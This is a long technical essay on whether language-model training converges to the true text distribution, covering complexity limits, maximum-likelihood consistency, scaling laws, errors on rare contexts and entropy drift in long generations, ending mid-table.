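A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and some next-token probabilities may need more. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Such a text is easy to write by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor the product. As far as anyone knows, this becomes infeasible for the product of two large random primes. The true conditional distribution puts nearly all its probability on the right factors, while a model that can't compute them has to spread its probability over many candidates.

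Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. In a simplified version of their idea, each document contains a logical formula, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)". The formula is followed by either a 0, which ends the document, or a 1 and then values of true and false that satisfy the formula. A finished document is easy to check by substituting the values. But right after the formula, the probability of a 1 is above zero only if some set of values satisfies it. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient general solution.

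Lin and colleagues allow the parameters to come from any amount of training, or even from an oracle. They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that stored hints of moderate size wouldn't make satisfiability easy. If so, the model can express the distribution only if its number of parameters grows faster than any power of the text's length.

Selection can cause a similar difficulty. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers an efficient model whose outputs are kept only if they pass an efficient check. If P ≠ NP, then in some cases no efficient token-by-token model can generate exactly the texts that pass. People select text in much the same way when they publish only proofs that work or programs that run.

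A model could still converge in the mathematical limit, since Lin and colleagues point out that with exponentially many parameters it can store any distribution over texts of a given length. But for some sources the approximation error would persist at any size anyone could build. It is unclear how much ordinary text is like this. Explicit factoring problems are rare, so failing at them would barely change the average loss. A model that works through hidden intermediate steps can also escape this limitation, but Lin and colleagues show that we can then no longer efficiently calculate the probability it gives to a text, which is what the loss measures.

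Cao and Vempala also prove a more encouraging result about a weaker goal than matching the true distribution. The goal is that no test of limited size can tell the model's text from real text by looking at the context and the next $k$ tokens. They study recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward.

Suppose such a test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin $\epsilon$. One can then lower the loss by at least $\epsilon^2/4k$ per token by making the flagged continuations less probable. A somewhat larger network can make this correction internally. So if training a larger network lowers the loss by less than that amount, no such test exists for the smaller one. For $k = 10$ tokens and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

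The required number of nodes doesn't depend on the length of the document, and it grows only polynomially with $k$. But the proof assumes that training finds the lowest expected loss at each size, which excludes estimation and optimisation error. The bound on running time also grows exponentially with $k$. This allows brute-force search, which is presumably how the theorem can hold even for text that contains factoring problems.

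### Enough text from a stable source

Now suppose that the family of models is fixed and contains the true distribution. Minimising the training loss means choosing the model that gives the training text the highest probability, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. As the text gets longer, each model's average loss on it approaches that model's expected loss. If the largest gap between the two across the whole family also shrinks to zero, a model with a high expected loss can't keep a low training loss by chance, and the model with the lowest training loss approaches the one with the lowest expected loss. That model is the true distribution, because the expected loss is the entropy plus the KL divergence. This property of maximum likelihood is called consistency.

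If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, then by the same argument maximum likelihood converges to the member with the smallest KL divergence from it. The econometrician Halbert White set out this result in 1982. For example, suppose two contexts are equally common, the true probability of A is 90% in one and 50% in the other, and the models can't tell the contexts apart. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives A a probability of 70% in both. The average KL divergence is 0.10 nats, and more text doesn't reduce it. If one context were more common, the model's probability would be closer to the true value for that context.

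*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026), a paper on how people read, adapts White's argument to language models. The standard proofs don't establish that the argument works for strings of any length. Cotterell's version assumes that documents are independent draws from one source, that their average length is finite, and that every model gives every token at least some fixed minimum probability. It also requires the model family to include the limits of sequences of its members, and training to find the best-fitting model in that family.

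The minimum probability prevents a single surprising token from making the loss infinite. But if the source never produces some token in some context, the minimum also puts the true distribution outside the family, though perhaps only slightly. Cotterell finds it plausible that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately right, but calls this "an assumption, not a theorem".

The limit of infinite data also assumes an endless supply of text from one unchanging source, which nobody has. As Cotterell notes, the distribution behind a corpus depends on who wrote the texts, when and for what purpose, so a model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* approaches a different distribution from one trained on Reddit. Suppose that a corpus covers ten years and that the usual answer to some question changed halfway through. If the context doesn't reveal the date, a model that matches the pooled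 text splits its probability between the old and new answers, so it matches neither period. If developers enlarge $D$ by adding text from new websites, they change the distribution that the model is supposed to approach.

### Why more parameters are not enough

The consistency argument holds the size of the model fixed while the data grow. If the data are fixed and the model grows instead, then with enough parameters and no regularization, the best fit reproduces the training text rather than the distribution it came from. This is because most long contexts occur only once in the training text, and the best fit gives probability 1 to the token that followed each of them.

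Suppose the training text contains a single answer to the 90-to-10 question, and the model gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%. Its expected loss on new text is 1.4 nats if the answer was A and 12.4 nats if it was B. Weighted by the 90% and 10% chances of those two cases, the average is about 2.5 nats, far worse than the 0.69 nats of a model that gives each answer 50%. If the model gave the answer it saw a probability of exactly 1, its expected loss would be infinite. According to Pan and colleagues, once a model has captured the regularities, any further drop in training loss comes from memorising randomness, such as different ways of phrasing the same fact.

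This is why Henighan and colleagues let $D$ go to infinity before $N$ and the computing power:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Big(\lim_{D\to\infty}L(N,D)\Big)=H.$$

For each model size, unlimited data remove the estimation error. Increasing the size then removes the approximation error, if larger models can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Henighan and colleagues explain that when data grow first in this way, "regularization will not be required". Regularisation is any method that stops a model from fitting its training text too closely, such as a penalty on large parameters. If the model instead grows without limit before each increase in data, an unregularised model memorises its training text, and its loss on new text need not approach the entropy.

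Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't show this danger. Its data term is the same for every model size, so it predicts the same loss whichever limit is taken first. They fitted it to training that typically passes over the text once, when a model has little chance to memorise. We therefore can't use the formula to predict what happens if a developer keeps enlarging a model and training it repeatedly on the same text.

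*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested the effect of training repeatedly on the same text. For up to about four passes, repeated text lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. With many more passes, the benefit of extra computation fell to zero.

Zou and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some loss must remain on fixed data, even with unlimited parameters and computation. They treat language as a collection of separate patterns and assume that a model can't learn a pattern it has never seen. A pattern with probability $p$ is missing from $D$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^D$. For a pattern that makes up one in a million samples, there is a 37% chance that a million samples don't contain it, in which case the model can't learn it however much computation is used. If learning a pattern takes several examples instead of one, the loss is higher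 but falls with $D$ at the same rate.

Regularisation can still make it safe for models to grow much faster than their data. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, study an ideal learner that doesn't commit to a single best fit. It averages the predictions of all the networks of a given width, weighted by how plausible each is in light of the data. They bound its error by

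$$\frac{\text{information in the learner's network about the source}}{T}+\text{misspecification error},$$

where $T$ is the number of training examples. The first term is the estimation error. In their worked case it grows only with logarithms of the width, so adding units does little harm. With ten inputs, their complexity parameter set to 100 and a million examples, widening the network from $10^4$ to $10^8$ units cuts their bound on the misspecification error from 0.03 to 0.000003 nats. The bound on the estimation error rises only from 0.06 to 0.19. The condition on $D$ therefore depends on how the learner handles networks that fit the data equally well, and a simple count of parameters per token can't settle it.

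### Whether training finds the best fit

Consistency theorems describe the best fit, which developers aren't guaranteed to find. They train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This process can get stuck in the loss's many local minima and flat regions, and developers often stop before it has settled. Cotterell notes that in the worst case even fitting a network of three nodes to a dataset is NP-complete. Real training needn't resemble the worst case, and in experiments training large networks does tend to produce good solutions, but those results don't guarantee the best fit.

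Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, try to include the training process. They assume that with unlimited data the trained network converges to a limit that depends on its starting parameters but not on which samples it saw. They measure misspecification from that limit, so it includes anything the training method can't learn, even if the network could represent it. A further term, the inferential error, covers the loss from using the network's output instead of the best prediction possible from its parameters. They write that they lack the theoretical tools to study this term, and they set it to zero for the rest of the analysis.

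If training always missed the best fit by the same amount, that error would simply become part of the fitted floor.

### Theories that start from convergence

Most of the papers that derive scaling laws mathematically assume that the model can learn its source completely, and then work out how quickly it does so. They therefore don't prove that the gap must close.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024) assume that a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer generates the data and that the learner uses finite networks of the same kind. Wider networks come ever closer to the source, so the misspecification error shrinks at least as fast as one over the width. Jeon and Van Roy chose an infinitely complex source because real models keep improving as they grow, whereas a finite source would eventually leave nothing more to learn. That choice is reasonable for their aim of finding the best balance between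 model size and data, but it gives no reason to think that people's writing resembles the output of such a network.

Zou and colleagues' assumptions lead even more directly to convergence. They begin with the loss above the entropy and write it as

$$\Delta L=\sum_k p_k q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of pattern $k$, and $q_k$ runs from 1 if the model hasn't learned the pattern to 0 if it has mastered it. They assume that frequencies fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and that a model with $N$ parameters can learn about the $N^{\gamma}$ most common patterns. The patterns it hasn't learned then account for a loss proportional to $N^{-\gamma(\alpha-1)}$. With limited data the loss is instead proportional to $D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$.

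These formulas connect the exponents to how common rare patterns are in language. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 would correspond to $\alpha\approx 1.39$ and $\gamma\approx 0.87$, both within the range that the theory allows. But this is a weak test, because two adjustable numbers can easily reproduce two exponents. The loss goes to zero because Zou and colleagues assume that larger models learn ever more patterns and that every pattern is learnable. If a small share of patterns were unlearnable at every model size, for instance because they required too much computation, the loss would approach a constant above the entropy.

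Pan and colleagues model text as coming from a source that combines a fixed grammar with a stock of facts that grows as more text appears. They assume an ideal learner that knows the general form of this source, and bound its excess loss by a grammar term that falls roughly as $1/D$ and a knowledge term that falls more slowly. Because new facts never stop appearing, no finite model can contain the whole source, so $N$ and $D$ must both keep growing. This source seems closer to real text than one with a fixed amount to learn, but the learner again starts with the right kind of model.

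### A test on languages with a known distribution

According to the convergence theorem in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a sufficiently expressive model fitted perfectly to unlimited independent samples gives every text its true probability. The theorem combines universal approximation with the consistency of maximum likelihood. Jiang tested it on an invented language, whose true distribution was known, so the gap between the model's distribution and the true one could be measured directly.

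Jiang's artificial languages have 18 letters and six "intentions" arranged in a circle. After each message, the intention either stays the same or changes to the next one, with equal probability. The source then generates a message letter by letter, and each letter depends only on the current intention and the previous letter. In the simplest language, each intention uses only its own three letters, while the other languages add a little noise so that the remaining letters can also appear. Jiang trained three-layer transformers with about 21 million parameters on increasing amounts of this text and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on unseen messages.

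The average difference shrank quickly as the training text grew. Models with longer context windows did slightly better, although they had no more parameters. This is good evidence that ordinary training can come close to a true distribution in a case where that distribution is known, and that optimisation error need not prevent this.

But the languages are extremely simple. In the one without noise, 54 letter-to-letter probabilities describe nearly everything the source does, while the model has 21 million parameters. The languages contain no facts to remember and nothing hard to compute. Jiang also measured the difference between the probabilities, which is a lenient standard for long strings because both probabilities are tiny, so their difference is small even if one is many times the other. Every model had about the same number of parameters, so the experiment shows that estimation error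 shrinks with more data in models already far larger than their source required.

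## Does a small average gap mean a small gap on every question?

Jiang's measurements were averages over many messages, and the loss in a scaling law is also an average. Even if a developer gets the average KL divergence down to 0.08 nats, the gap on the one question a person asks could be far larger.

The refitted Chinchilla constants imply a gap of 0.08 nats for an infinitely large model trained on as much text as Chinchilla.

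### What an average allows

Write $g(c)$ for the gap in context $c$, meaning the KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's. Write $\pi(c)$ for the share of positions in the text that have $c$ as their context. The average gap is

$$\bar g=\sum_c \pi(c)\,g(c).$$

No gap can be negative, so good predictions in one context can't cancel bad ones in another. If a share $f$ of positions have a gap of at least $a$, those positions alone contribute at least $fa$ to the average. Therefore

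$$f\le\frac{\bar g}{a},$$

which is Markov's inequality. An average of 0.08 nats still allows up to 16% of positions to have a gap of 0.5 nats or more, or up to 0.8% to have a gap of 10 nats or more. On the earlier question, where the data give A 90% of the time, a model with a gap of 0.5 nats could give A only 42% and so rank B first.

The 16% figure is a worst case, because it requires the other 84% of positions to have no gap. A model with a gap of 0.08 nats at every position would have the same loss.

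Pinsker's inequality converts a gap into a limit on errors in probability. For any event $A$, such as the next token being "Ottawa",

$$|p(A)-q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In a context where the gap is 0.08 nats, the model's probability for any event is therefore within $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$ of the true one. If the true probability of an answer is 90%, the model gives it at least 70%. (With only two possible answers, an exact calculation narrows the range to between 74% and 98%.)

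A small gap on a question limits the difference between the true probability of an answer and the model's estimate, but not their ratio. If an answer has a true probability of 1%, a model could estimate it at one in 100,000 and add only 0.06 nats to the gap. That error hardly matters to someone who wants the most likely answer, but it would make an estimate of a rare side effect a thousand times too low.

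By Pinsker's inequality, a model can be wrong about an event's probability by 0.5 only where its gap is at least 0.5 nats, and by Markov's inequality, that happens at no more than 16% of positions. As the average gap goes to zero, so does the share of positions with a gap above any fixed size. Convergence on average therefore implies convergence at almost all positions, with each context counted as often as it occurs in the text.

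### Questions that hardly ever come up

Consider a kind of question that makes up one billionth of the text. Suppose the data always give the same answer to it and the model gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is a gap of 10 nats. This error adds

$$10^{-9}\times 10=0.00000001\text{ nats}$$

to the average loss. The reconstructed Chinchilla losses were accurate only to about 0.01 nats, a million times as much. So a model that answered these questions perfectly and one that nearly always got them wrong would have indistinguishable losses.

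The average gap would have to fall below $5\times10^{-10}$ nats to guarantee, on its own, a gap below 0.5 nats on these questions. In the refitted formula, shrinking the data term that far takes more than $10^{22}$ times as many tokens. A model may well learn the answers much sooner, but finding out requires testing it on these questions. Facts that few web pages mention are an obvious place to look for large gaps.

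Users also don't ask questions in proportion to how often those questions occur in the model's training text. If 1% of their questions were of this rare kind, the same error would add 0.1 nats to the average gap over their questions, more than the model's entire average gap on the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that a model whose average improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically in rare, safety-critical cases. It recommends combining scaling predictions with stress tests and task-specific evaluations.

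### Contexts that never occur

If a context has probability zero in the data, its term in the sum is zero whatever the model predicts, so the loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions there. There is also no true conditional distribution for the model to approach, because calculating one would mean dividing by the context's probability, which is zero.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed this with a tiny artificial language. Its strings follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model could still complete it in a way that obeys the first.

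They trained a transformer on the language and gave it prompts of this kind. The model made the numbers match 43.7% of the time on average, while untrained models never did. They then trained two more models with extra examples of how to complete such prompts, helpful for one model and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed greatly in how often they followed the rule on the impossible prompts.

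Real prompts are more likely to be extremely improbable than impossible. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for improbable prompts, about a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a distribution that has this ability. For any positive KL divergence, however small, they can construct a second distribution that lacks the ability but is within that divergence of the first, as long as the prompt contains enough examples.

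The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that training produces them. Real language models do learn from examples in their prompts, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. On this view, a model may behave sensibly in very unusual contexts, but its low loss does not guarantee this.

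### Smooth curves for single pictures, steps for single tokens

These arguments only show what is possible, but Henighan and colleagues measured the loss of every model on each of a thousand random 32-by-32-pixel test images. Their result is the best evidence that a falling average reflects improvement nearly everywhere. In essentially all cases, the loss on an individual image followed a smooth power law plus a constant, just as the average did. The same was true across the range of losses, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. A quick check of random text sequences showed the same pattern.

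This makes it unlikely that larger models fail to improve on some common kind of picture. But a kind that makes up one in a million pictures would probably not appear in a sample of a thousand. The loss on a single picture is also an average, taken over 3,072 tokens for a picture of this size. A model could get much worse at predicting a few of those tokens without visibly changing the curve, but the answer to a short question may depend on a single token.

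The loss on a single token falls less smoothly than the average loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the losses of individual tokens in over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, fell over a short stretch and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, but at very different points for different tokens. Adding up these staggered drops reproduced the smooth curve of the average loss.

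Models learned the tokens in a fairly regular order, frequent ones early and rare ones late. They learned tokens in books and general web pages before those in mathematics, and those in reasoning problems and code later still. Tokens that could be predicted only from a long context also came late. A model of any given size may therefore have finished learning to predict some tokens and hardly begun on others.

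Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with equal numbers of each. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the model mastered the shortest expressions early and still did much worse on the longest. The overall curve alone did not show which expressions the model had mastered.

An earlier study, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found steps less often. It measured the Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens' losses dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but most fell at several sizes. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues fitted each token with a one-step curve, which would merge several nearby drops into one. In both studies, losses on individual tokens often fall in ways that the average curve doesn't predict.

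Michaud and colleagues also found that losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits accounted for most of the average loss. Some of those tokens are unpredictable, so a high loss on them need not mean a large gap between the model and the true distribution. Still, a small part of the text largely determines the average loss that scaling laws describe.

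### Harder problems than those in training

Henighan and colleagues measured how far improvement carries over to unfamiliar contexts. They trained models on generated mathematics problems at difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had a lower loss on the training distribution. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well at every level.

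Progress on familiar problems did carry over to harder ones, which is partly encouraging. But the team expected some loss to remain on problems above level 10 even if the training loss went to zero, consistent with the fitted floor for harder problems. On these problems, extra parameters gave no separate advantage that might have closed the gap.

Larger models had a higher loss than some smaller ones on two kinds of probability problem, although they gave more correct answers. On the rest of the problems, the loss improved with size. Henighan and colleagues left the two kinds out of their trends because the poor losses would have dominated the trends.

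Scores on whole tasks don't reliably follow the average either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analysed existing data on how task performance changes as training loss falls. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

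None of these studies measured the gap on real text directly, because nobody knows the true distribution. But two models that both match it must also match each other, which can be tested. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five models of each size with the same design but different random seeds. At many points during training, they measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions at 4,662 positions in English text and code.

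The models didn't simply grow more alike. Their agreement went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Almost equal probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Overall token frequencies, largely ignoring context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Each model begins to use context in its own way |
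| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Models make better use of earlier text |

The loss fell throughout, including in the third phase, when the models were getting closer to the data's distribution on average but further from each other. This is possible because models that ignore context make the same mistakes, but once they have partly learned to use it, their mistakes can differ.

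In the last phase of training, the larger models became more alike, as expected if scale brings models towards a single distribution. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The agreement was also uneven. By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens they disagreed more than before training, even though their loss on those tokens had fallen almost continuously. The disagreement was over 200 times as large where the next token was the fragment "LEY" as where it was "ptions".

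Pinsker's inequality makes it possible to draw a conclusion about the true distribution from such disagreements. Suppose one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more, so at least one has a gap of at least $2\times0.3^2=0.18$ nats. (The same reasoning lies behind using an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, to spot unreliable predictions.)

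Agreement is therefore necessary for convergence but not sufficient. The untrained models agreed fairly well, though all of them were useless at predicting text. At step 256 the models agreed closely because they had all learned how common each token is and very little else. Fully trained models can also share errors, since they have the same design and training text. In the earlier example of two contexts that the models can't tell apart, models trained from every seed would give the same wrong probability.

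Fehlauer and colleagues compared models that are tiny by present standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones may agree much better on rare words. But the results show that agreement doesn't necessarily grow steadily even when loss falls steadily, and that it can be well below average on the words that carry most of the content.

### Improbable and impossible events

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a comparison on which scale didn't help. They gave base models pairs of sentences that differed in one word and checked which got the higher probability. One sentence described something possible, such as a doctor discovering a cure, and the other something impossible, such as a stamp discovering one.

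The models were good at this when the possible event was also typical. They did worse when it was unusual, and worse again when the impossible word was related to the rest of the sentence. In one of these hardest pairs, the possible sentence was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the impossible one ended in "brake" instead. No model did better than chance on pairs of this kind, in English or in Mandarin, and on average the models gave a higher probability to the impossible sentence.

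Michaelov and colleagues tested the effect of size by running the English pairs on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Performance on the other comparisons generally improved with training, and the largest models tended to perform best by the end. Performance on the hardest pairs never rose above chance, and if anything the larger models got worse on them as training went on. They suggest that models rely on how closely a word is related to its context, which is usually a good guide to what comes next.

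A large relative error on a rare word barely raises the loss, so training does little to correct it. Suppose "explorer" has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 after "the car was given a parking ticket by the", and a model gives it 1 in a million. This tenfold error adds about 0.000014 nats to the gap in that context, and even less to the average gap, because the context is rare.

It is less clear whether the models are wrong about the data, since people hardly ever write either sentence and "brake" could conceivably be the more common continuation in text. The test also covers only one type of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something that requires a living being, and it has just 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The Pythia results do show that average loss can improve across one series of models by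 an amount equivalent to years of progress, without any improvement on a simple comparison.

### Rare sentences from a known source

An older experiment avoided the problem of the unknown distribution by using a language model as the source. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a medium-sized version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They treated the sentences it generated as a language. Because they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence in that language, they could train new models on a sample and check how closely the new models' probabilities matched the original ones.

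The new models gave unseen sentences from the language too little probability on average. Any imperfect model would, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence. It is more informative that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes through a sample of a million sentences, one model gave almost exactly the right probabilities to the sentences it had trained on, whether common or rare, but not to new ones.

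Training on fresh sentences in every round, up to a total of 30 million, reduced the shortfall at first, but it then levelled off for most of the distribution. Some of the new models had the same design as the source, so they could in principle have represented it exactly. Their remaining error must therefore have come from the limited sample or from training.

LeBrun and colleagues also looked for where the missing probability had gone by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in test sentences, up to 30 times each. The models gave the badly damaged sentences more probability than the source did. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) offers an explanation based on the loss. If a token occurs after the model assigned it almost no probability, the loss is very large, so a model that can't identify which tokens are impossible gets a lower expected loss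 by giving every token a little probability. Spreading 1% of the probability over tokens that never occur adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss.

These models were small by current standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters and very little training text, so the point at which their errors levelled off is weak evidence about today's models. Rare sentences also tend to be long, so part of the larger shortfall on them may come from small errors on each token adding up.

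## Do small errors per token stay small over a long answer?

Small errors on single tokens add up over a long text, and there is an exact rule for the total. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the probabilities that the data and the model give to whole texts of $T$ tokens, and $p$ and $q$ for their next-token probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

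$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Averaged over texts drawn from the data, the left side is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts. On the right, averaging over $x_t$ while holding the earlier tokens fixed turns each term into $g(x_{<t})$, the gap in that context. Therefore

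$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[g(x_{<t})\big].$$

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the gap for a whole answer is the sum of the gaps at each token, with every context taken from real text. At the earlier figure of 0.08 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a total gap of 24 nats, if its tokens are about as hard to predict as average text. Reducing the total to 0.08 nats would require a gap per token 300 times smaller. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that would require about 6 million times as much training text, even for an infinitely large model.

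### What a gap of 24 nats means

Since $e^{24}$ is about 26 billion, the model typically gives a real 300-token answer a probability about 26 billion times too low. This is less serious than it sounds, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable anyway. If text has an entropy of 1.82 nats per token, a typical answer of this length has a true probability of about $10^{-237}$, and the model gives it about $10^{-248}$.

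The total also doesn't show whether the errors concern content or wording. Suppose that at each of 300 points a writer picks one of two synonyms with equal probability, while the model picks the first one 69% of the time. Each choice adds about 0.08 nats, so the total is again about 24 nats, although the content is the same. Counting the synonyms would still make it easy to tell the model from the writer, because the model would use the first one about 207 times and the writer about 150 times.

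At the other extreme, a model could phrase everything perfectly and make its whole error on one token, by giving the only answer found in the data a probability of 1 in 26 billion. So the gap between the two answer distributions can be anywhere from 0 to 24 nats. Pinsker's inequality doesn't narrow this range, because it gives no guarantee once the total error reaches 2 nats, which happens here after only 25 tokens.

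### Why generating text is harder than predicting it

The chain rule uses contexts from real text, as training does. When a model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early mistake can lead to contexts that rarely or never occur in real text.

In the earlier example, the model spreads 1% of its probability over tokens that never occur in the current context. This adds only 3 nats of loss over 300 tokens, but a generated answer of that length has a $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%, chance of containing at least one such token. After that token, the context never occurs in the data, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts next, and the model may recover or make more errors.

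*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this drift by comparing a model's average loss on human text with the entropy of its generations, which is the average negative log probability it gives to its own text. The two would be equal if the model matched the data perfectly.

GPT-2's loss was 3.17 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely next tokens. The entropy of its long generations was 4.11 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among 61.2. Entropy was also higher than the loss for the three other models tested, two of which were of an older, non-transformer type.

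They also proved a limit on how large the difference can be. In the shortened form that later work uses, a model with an average gap of $\varepsilon$ nats per token can have an entropy at step $t$ that differs from its loss by as much as

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.08$ and $t=300$ this is about 5 nats, far more than the loss of about 1.9 nats that the refitted formula implies. The original result covers the average over a text of $T$ tokens, for a model mixed with a little random noise, and it has an additional factor that depends on the vocabulary size $M$:

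$$|\text{loss}-\text{entropy}|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

The square root comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to whole texts, whose total gap grows with $T$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is 75 nats, but the entropy of a next-token distribution over that vocabulary can't exceed 10.8 nats. For a 300-token answer, the bound therefore rules out nothing unless the gap per token is below about 0.0017 nats.

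Braverman and colleagues give an example in which the damage is this severe. A model matches the data distribution exactly, except that at every token it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random words. For answers of $T=300$ tokens, the gap is about 0.003 nats per token. Yet 63% of the model's answers turn into random words before they end, and random words make up 37% of everything it writes. If real text has an entropy of 1.8 nats per token, the model's generations have about 5 nats per token.

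The bound describes the worst case, so a real model with the same average gap may drift much less. The bound also implies that, for answers of a fixed length, the drift would go to zero if the gap per token did.

### Rare items and the speed of improvement

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether scale reduces the drift. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its loss on human text. Ordinary calibration compares stated probabilities with how often events happen. Text tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. For example, one low-entropy sample from a 14-billion-parameter model was a long numbered list of tropical storms.

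Entropy calibration is necessary but not sufficient for matching the data. For example, a model that ignored context and drew each word according to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated in this sense but useless.

To predict how the drift should change with more data, Cao and colleagues analysed a toy model that draws its output at random from the tokens in its training text. Some of those tokens are singletons, which occur only once in the text. If the toy model produces a singleton, it derails and draws everything afterwards from a distribution with higher entropy. If $q$ is the chance of producing a singleton at each step and $C$ is the increase in entropy after derailing, the average entropy at step $t$ is roughly

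$$H_0+qtC$$

while $qt$ is small, where $H_0$ is the entropy before derailing. The drift is therefore proportional to $q$.

The value of $q$ is the share of training tokens that are singletons, which is called the singleton mass. The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing used this share to estimate what fraction of the tokens in new text will be missing from a sample, and Good published the estimate in 1953. Suppose a million tokens include 20,000 singletons. A token removed at random has a 2% chance of being a singleton, in which case the remaining text doesn't contain it. So about 2% of the tokens in new text should be ones that the sample lacks.

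How quickly the singleton mass falls with more data depends on how common rare items are. Suppose the item of rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. In a sample of $m$ tokens, the items that occur about once have probabilities near $1/m$, and so ranks near $m^{1/\alpha}$. The number of singletons grows at the same rate, and dividing by $m$ gives

$$\text{singleton mass}\propto m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

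If $\alpha$ is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the singleton mass to 46% of its former value. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, the mass falls only to 81%, and for $\alpha$ close to 1 it hardly changes, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare items. Rare words alone don't derail language models, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the argument also applies to concepts, so that larger models keep encountering new phenomena that they see only once.

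### The drift in 19 models

They then measured the drift in 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia), with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming problems. For each of 5,000 examples per dataset, a model received 128 tokens of human text, plus any writing prompt or programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

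On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end. In the models' own text, the entropy kept rising. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the difference between entropy and loss as the models grew:

| Dataset | Measured $\alpha$ | Exponent predicted by $1/\alpha-1$ | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
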